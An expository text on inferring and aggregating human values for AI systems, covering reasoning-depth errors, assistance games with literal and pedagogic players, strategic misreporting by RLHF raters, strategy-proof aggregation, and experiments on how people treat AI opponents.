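The theorems describe worst cases, so an analyst cannot guarantee a good estimate, though a given estimate may still be good. A short list of plausible features, like the three in the driving study, rules out rewards as strange as those in the shop example, but it protects the analyst only if it includes the person's real concerns.

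### Adding up several people's values

A machine that serves a group may have to combine its estimates of what each person wants, for instance by adding them. Errors that would be harmless if it served only one person can then change its decision.

The simplest problem is scale. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that if the learner assumes the wrong precision for a person, her estimated rewards are the true ones multiplied by her actual precision divided by the assumed one. Suppose a plan is worth 3 to Ann and −4 to Ben, for a total of −1. If Ann's precision is 2, Ben's is 1, and the learner assumes 1 for both, it estimates Ann's gain as 6 and the total as 2. The learner gets the sign of each person's reward right, but gives Ann's twice the weight it should because she chooses more carefully.

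An analyst who misjudges people's reasoning depth can get the total wrong even when they know everyone's precision. For example, two drivers on the narrow road each go 73% of the time, one at level 1 with s = 1.1 and the other at level 2 with s = 3.1. A longer merging lane would spare each of them half a near miss per trip on average, but each would lose 1 to delay. The total benefit is 0.5 × (1.1 + 3.1) = 2.1, slightly more than the total loss of 2. An analyst who takes both drivers for level 1 estimates the benefit at 1.1 and rejects the lane.

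Reasoning depth also affects how much people seem to care about each other. If an analyst mistakes selfish level-2 stag hunters for level 1, they appear to have α = −0.46. Suppose the analyst misreads Ann this way but correctly sees Ben as selfish. When the analyst adds up their values, Ben's gains count once for him and −0.46 times for Ann, so the mistake about Ann's depth reduces the weight on his gains from 1 to 0.54. A plan that gives Ben 3 and costs Ann 2 should total 1, but the analyst calculates −0.4.

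Observing more people would not solve this problem. Random errors tend to cancel out in a large group, but if the analyst misjudges everyone's depth of reasoning in the same direction, the average error stays the same however many people are observed. If depth differs between groups, for instance because one group has more practice, the analyst will systematically give some groups too much weight.

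Villin and Dimitrakakis show in a simulation that such errors can stop an AI from helping. Three simulated chefs, who were selfish or slightly spiteful, worked in pairs. The researchers estimated the chefs' rewards, then replaced one chef with an AI partner that put a chosen weight on the other chef's estimated reward. With data from all three pairs, the AI helped the chef almost as well as one given the true rewards. With an existing method that used data from only one pair, a higher weight on the chef's reward did not make the chef better off and sometimes made things worse.

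An analyst can avoid some of these errors by measuring everybody's values against the same outcome, such as a dollar or a minute of delay. This fixes the scale by assuming that a dollar or a minute matters equally to everyone. She can also add up only people's intrinsic rewards, leaving out their concern for each other. If she includes that concern, a person with kind friends counts for more than a person without any, even when her estimates are perfect.

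The decision should also account for uncertainty about how many steps ahead people reason. *Bayesian Inverse Games with High-Dimensional Multi-Modal Observations* (2026) warns that a planner relying on single best estimates of others' objectives can commit to unsafe actions, and it estimates a range of plausible objectives instead. But its method assumes Nash equilibrium, so the range doesn't allow for people reasoning only a step or two ahead. The analyst should repeat the calculation for each plausible depth of reasoning. If the decision changes, as it does for the merging lane, she needs better evidence of what the drivers expected from each other before she adds up what they want.

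## When people know that a machine is learning from them or playing against them

The drivers in the merging study were not trying to show anyone what they wanted, but people who know that a machine is learning from them may choose an action partly for its effect on the machine. If the machine's method of inference ignores this motive, its estimate of their values will be wrong. If the machine is also their opponent, they have to guess how it reasons, and they may care less about its payoff than they would about a person's.

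### Teaching a machine what you want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues, 2016) describes how a machine learns from a person as a game between the two, which researchers now call an assistance game. Both players receive the same reward, but only the person knows what it depends on, so both gain when she teaches and the machine learns.

Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, distinguish four levels of reasoning in such games. A literal person pursues her goal and ignores the machine. A literal machine assumes that the person is literal and looks for the goal that best explains her actions. A pedagogic person picks actions that will lead a literal machine to the right goal, and a pedagogic machine assumes that the person is pedagogic. These are levels 0 to 3 of a level-k model in which people and machines alternate, except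 that a level-0 person pursues a goal instead of choosing at random.

In Milli and Dragan's example, a robot doesn't know whether it may walk on the grass, so it watches a person who does. She can reach her destination equally well over the grass or along the pavement. Suppose the robot starts out 80% sure that the grass is fine. If it is fine, a literal person takes each route half of the time. If it is not, she always takes the pavement. When she takes the pavement, a literal robot puts the probability that the grass is fine at

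(0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1) = 2/3.

A pedagogic person always crosses the grass when this is allowed, because crossing leaves no doubt that it is. A pedagogic robot that sees her on the pavement therefore infers that the grass is off limits. The table shows how often each robot's best guess about the grass is right.

| | Literal person | Pedagogic person |
|---|---|---|
| **Literal robot** | 80% | 80% |
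| **Pedagogic robot** | 60% | 100% |

Milli and Dragan prove that, whenever the two players share a payoff, a literal machine paired with a pedagogic person does at least as well as a pedagogic machine paired with a literal person. The literal machine is by definition the best response to a literal person, so a pedagogic machine cannot do better with a literal person. A pedagogic person adapts to the literal machine, so she does at least as well with it as a literal person does.

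The theorem is about results, not how much each mistake lowers them. In the table, each mistake lowers the result by 20 percentage points compared with the right assumption, and the two robots do equally well on average if half of all people teach. The literal robot is the safer choice because its worst result is better than the other robot's.

Milli and Dragan also used data from 60 people who crossed a grid of coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some participants earned points only for their own route. Others knew that a learner would watch them and then cross another grid, and that they would earn the learner's points too. The machine had to work out which colours were safe. It did worse when it wrongly assumed teaching than when it wrongly assumed literal behaviour, as the theorem predicts. But even with people who were trying to teach, it did slightly worse when it assumed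 teaching than when it assumed literal behaviour, though not significantly.

One reason is that not everyone who tries to teach does it the way the pedagogic model assumes. The literal model described 30% of them better than the pedagogic one. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a mixture, the pedagogic machine's accuracy fell to 90%. That would still have beaten the literal machine, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways. The learner in this experiment was also a person, and people may teach machines differently.

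A mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour predicted people's routes far better than either alone, but it did not improve the machine's inferences about the colours. Milli and Dragan prove that the model that best predicts what people do can be worse for inferring what they want. Analysts across the field usually choose a model of reasoning by how well it predicts choices, so they risk choosing one that is worse for inferring values.

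Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, defend the pedagogic machine for a different reason. In the grass example, the literal robot guesses that the grass is fine whichever way the person walks, so she cannot signal that it should keep off. Their own example has the same structure. A person and a robot complete one of two shapes from blocks. A block at the side fits both shapes, but a block on top fits only one. If a literal robot initially gives the other shape a probability below one third, it never builds that shape, however carefully the person chooses. A pedagogic robot treats a block at the side as a signal for that shape and builds it.

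This control helps only people who know the signal. A literal person who takes the pavement for no particular reason will accidentally keep a pedagogic robot off the grass. Using the signal also requires very fine judgement, because it benefits the person only if the literal robot she imagines might respond to it by mistake. With a starting probability of 20% and a robot precision of 10, the right signal raises her expected payoff by only about 0.0025, compared with a value of 2 for the finished shape. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac offer theory and simulations, so we don't yet know whether people would use such signals.

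### Exaggerating to influence an average

Most commercial systems learn from many people who want different things, and some of them can gain by misleading the machine. Suppose three people say how detailed a chatbot's answers should be, from 0 to 10, and the company uses the average. Ann wants 4, Ben wants 5 and Cara wants 9, and each knows what the others want. At level 0 they report honestly. At level 1 each expects the others to be honest and reports the number that brings the average closest to what she or he wants.

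| | Ann reports | Ben reports | Cara reports | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Level 0** | 4 | 5 | 9 | 6 |
| **Level 1** | 0 | 2 | 10 | 4 |
| **Level 2** | 0 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

For example, Ben needs the reports to add up to 15, so he reports 2 if he expects the others to report 4 and 9. Reasoning beyond level 2 changes nothing.

A company that takes level-1 reports at face value will conclude that Ben wants very little detail. Conversely, if all three are honest but the company assumes they are at level 1, it will infer from their reports of 4, 5 and 9 that they want 5.5, 5.75 and 6.75. The average is still right, but the disagreement looks only a quarter as large as it is.

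Chatbot developers more often ask people which of two answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they fit a reward function to these choices, usually with the logit rule, and train the chatbot to score highly on it. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the developer pools the choices without tracking who made them, a rater gains by choosing as if her preferences were stronger than they are.

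Suppose one rater prefers answer A with log-odds of 1, and two others prefer answer B equally strongly. If they choose honestly but with some noise, they pick A 73%, 27% and 27% of the time, and the trained chatbot gives A 42% of the time. If the first rater picks A every time, the chatbot's figure rises to 51%. The developer can't tell whether she is exaggerating, cares more than the others or makes fewer mistakes, because it can infer only the product of payoff and precision from her choices. If everybody chose without noise, nobody would gain by exaggerating.

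Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study how much damage one strategic rater can do. In one of their examples, answer A scores 1/2 on each of two qualities, while answer B scores 3/4 on the first and 0 on the second. One rater values only the first quality and the other only the second. Their payoffs add up to 1 for A and 3/4 for B, so the machine should choose A. But if the first rater pretends to dislike the second quality as much as the other rater likes it, their preferences about that quality cancel out and the machine chooses B. Her payoff rises from 1/2 to 3/4, and the other rater gets nothing. They also prove that, in the worst case, a single strategic rater can destroy almost all of the group's benefit.

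### Making honesty the best policy

A method is strategy-proof if nobody can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. If the company used the median of the three reports instead of the average, it would choose 5, and neither Ann nor Cara could move the result towards her own wish. The drawback is that the median ignores how far apart people are, so it would still be 5 if Cara wanted 6.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that this drawback can be severe. Without further assumptions, every strategy-proof method for k raters sometimes achieves no more than 1/k of the best possible total payoff. They avoid this limit by assuming that the machine can vary each relevant quality of its answers independently of the others. Their method separately estimates the weight each rater gives to each quality, takes the median weight for each quality, and allows for errors in the estimates by choosing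 the behaviour with the best worst-case result.

Those errors leave raters some reason to lie, but the upper limit on what they can gain by lying halves when each rater judges four times as many pairs of answers. The total payoff approaches the best possible as the number of raters grows, provided the number of judgements per rater grows faster than the square of the number of raters. These theorems assume idealised raters whose preferences are linear in known features.

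Wojtowicz and colleagues examine a method that answers each question as a randomly drawn rater would. Nobody gains by lying, because a rater's report matters only when the machine is answering on her behalf. The method can do very badly if a few people care intensely about something and most people mildly prefer the opposite. The loss was limited in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. But the researchers calculated this loss from estimated preferences and did not test whether the method makes people more honest.

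Another approach is to reward honesty directly. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes payment schemes that encourage honest answers even when nobody can check them. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) proposes giving honest raters more influence or pay over time.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats raters as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, but many people may never work this out. Strategy-proof methods have an advantage here over attempts to correct for exaggeration, because they make honesty a best response to any belief about the other raters. The developer therefore doesn't need to know how many steps people reason.

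But people don't always notice when an action is best whatever others do. In a guessing game with only two players and a target below the average, zero always wins or ties. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025), 72 students played two versions of this game, and only 16 chose zero even once. Some raters may similarly try to outwit a strategy-proof method. Raters who don't think about the method at all will probably just say what they prefer, which is what the method requires.

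Sincere ratings can also be unreliable. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people often answer with no real opinion or with one formed on the spot. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters from existing data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who looks only for manipulation may mistake these unreliable answers for strategy, and a strategy-proof method cannot recover preferences that people don't have.

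*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) provides direct evidence that people change their behaviour to influence a machine. In five experiments, people accepted or refused offers in the ultimatum game. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU, the researchers' university. Participants who believed they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when this cost them money, and continued to do so after learning that the training had ended.

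This can mislead an analyst who uses the Fehr–Schmidt payoff function. A responder who accepts 3 dollars out of 10 must put a weight of less than 0.75 on being behind. If she refuses the same offer to set an example for the machine, the analyst will infer a weight above 0.75. Her refusal may still be sincere, since she may want future machines to treat people fairly. But the analyst would need to include that wish in the responder's payoff function rather than treat it as envy.

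### Playing against a machine

Barak and Costa-Gomes also had their students guess two thirds of the average in groups of three, first against two other students and later against two chatbots, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The average guess was 29 against people and 23 against the chatbots, and the share of students who chose zero rose from 4% to 15%.

Of the 11 students who chose zero against the chatbots, 6 expected them to reason their way to zero, and 4 expected them to cooperate so that everyone would share the prize. Both chatbots had chosen 50. The students' mistake did not hurt their results, because any guess below 50 beats two opponents who choose 50. Teo notes that more capable models come closer to equilibrium, so expecting a low guess is more reasonable today.

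Practice may explain some of the difference, since everybody played against people first. In one of the four sessions, the game against people was also the first game of the experiment. Without that session, the difference in average guesses shrinks from 6 to about 4 and is no longer significant.

Lower guesses mainly reflect what students expected of the chatbots. In bargaining, people may also care less about what a machine gets. In *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026), 2,234 people divided 12 points in groups of three, over ten rounds. Any two players could agree on a division, and the points lost value as time passed. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI, but every player was human.

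In groups with both labels, players labelled as AI earned about 18% less per round. When players labelled as human faced one opponent of each kind, their first proposals gave the human 3.3 points on average and the supposed AI 2.4. They may have expected an AI to accept less, or cared less about its earnings. Godazgar and colleagues cannot separate these explanations, but they told some participants that the AI was acting for a human. If people made low offers only because they thought a machine had no use for money, this information should have removed the earnings gap. The gap barely changed, from £0.160 to £0.148 per round, although a modest effect is still possible.

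Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, found that people made choices that lowered payoffs in all five games when a language model decided for their partner. An earlier version of the study, *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (2024), gives some evidence that people's values played a part. When an AI responded for the other person, the average ultimatum offer fell from 4.81 to 4.53, and participants said they cared less about equality (2.98 instead of 3.26 on a scale from 0 to 4). When participants did not know whether they faced a person or an AI, they behaved much as they did towards people.

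The effect does not always appear. Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation*, found that contributions in a public-goods game depended on how the group behaved, not on whether one member was labelled an AI. Players saw only anonymous, group-level information, so they could not single out the supposed AI. How experimenters describe a machine may also matter. *Descriptions of artificial opponents shape human competitive behaviour* (2026) reports such an effect in an auction experiment with 1,395 people.

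A machine that learns from its own dealings with people may therefore underestimate how much they care about each other, even if they behave the same way towards people and machines. For example, the mildly generous stag hunter (α = 0.25) chooses Stag 73% of the time with a human partner she does not fully trust. She may also choose Stag 73% of the time with a machine, because she puts no value on its earnings but is certain that it will cooperate. Announcing that the partner has chosen Stag would again reveal the difference in how much she cares, because she would then choose Stag 88% of the time with the person but still 73% with the machine.
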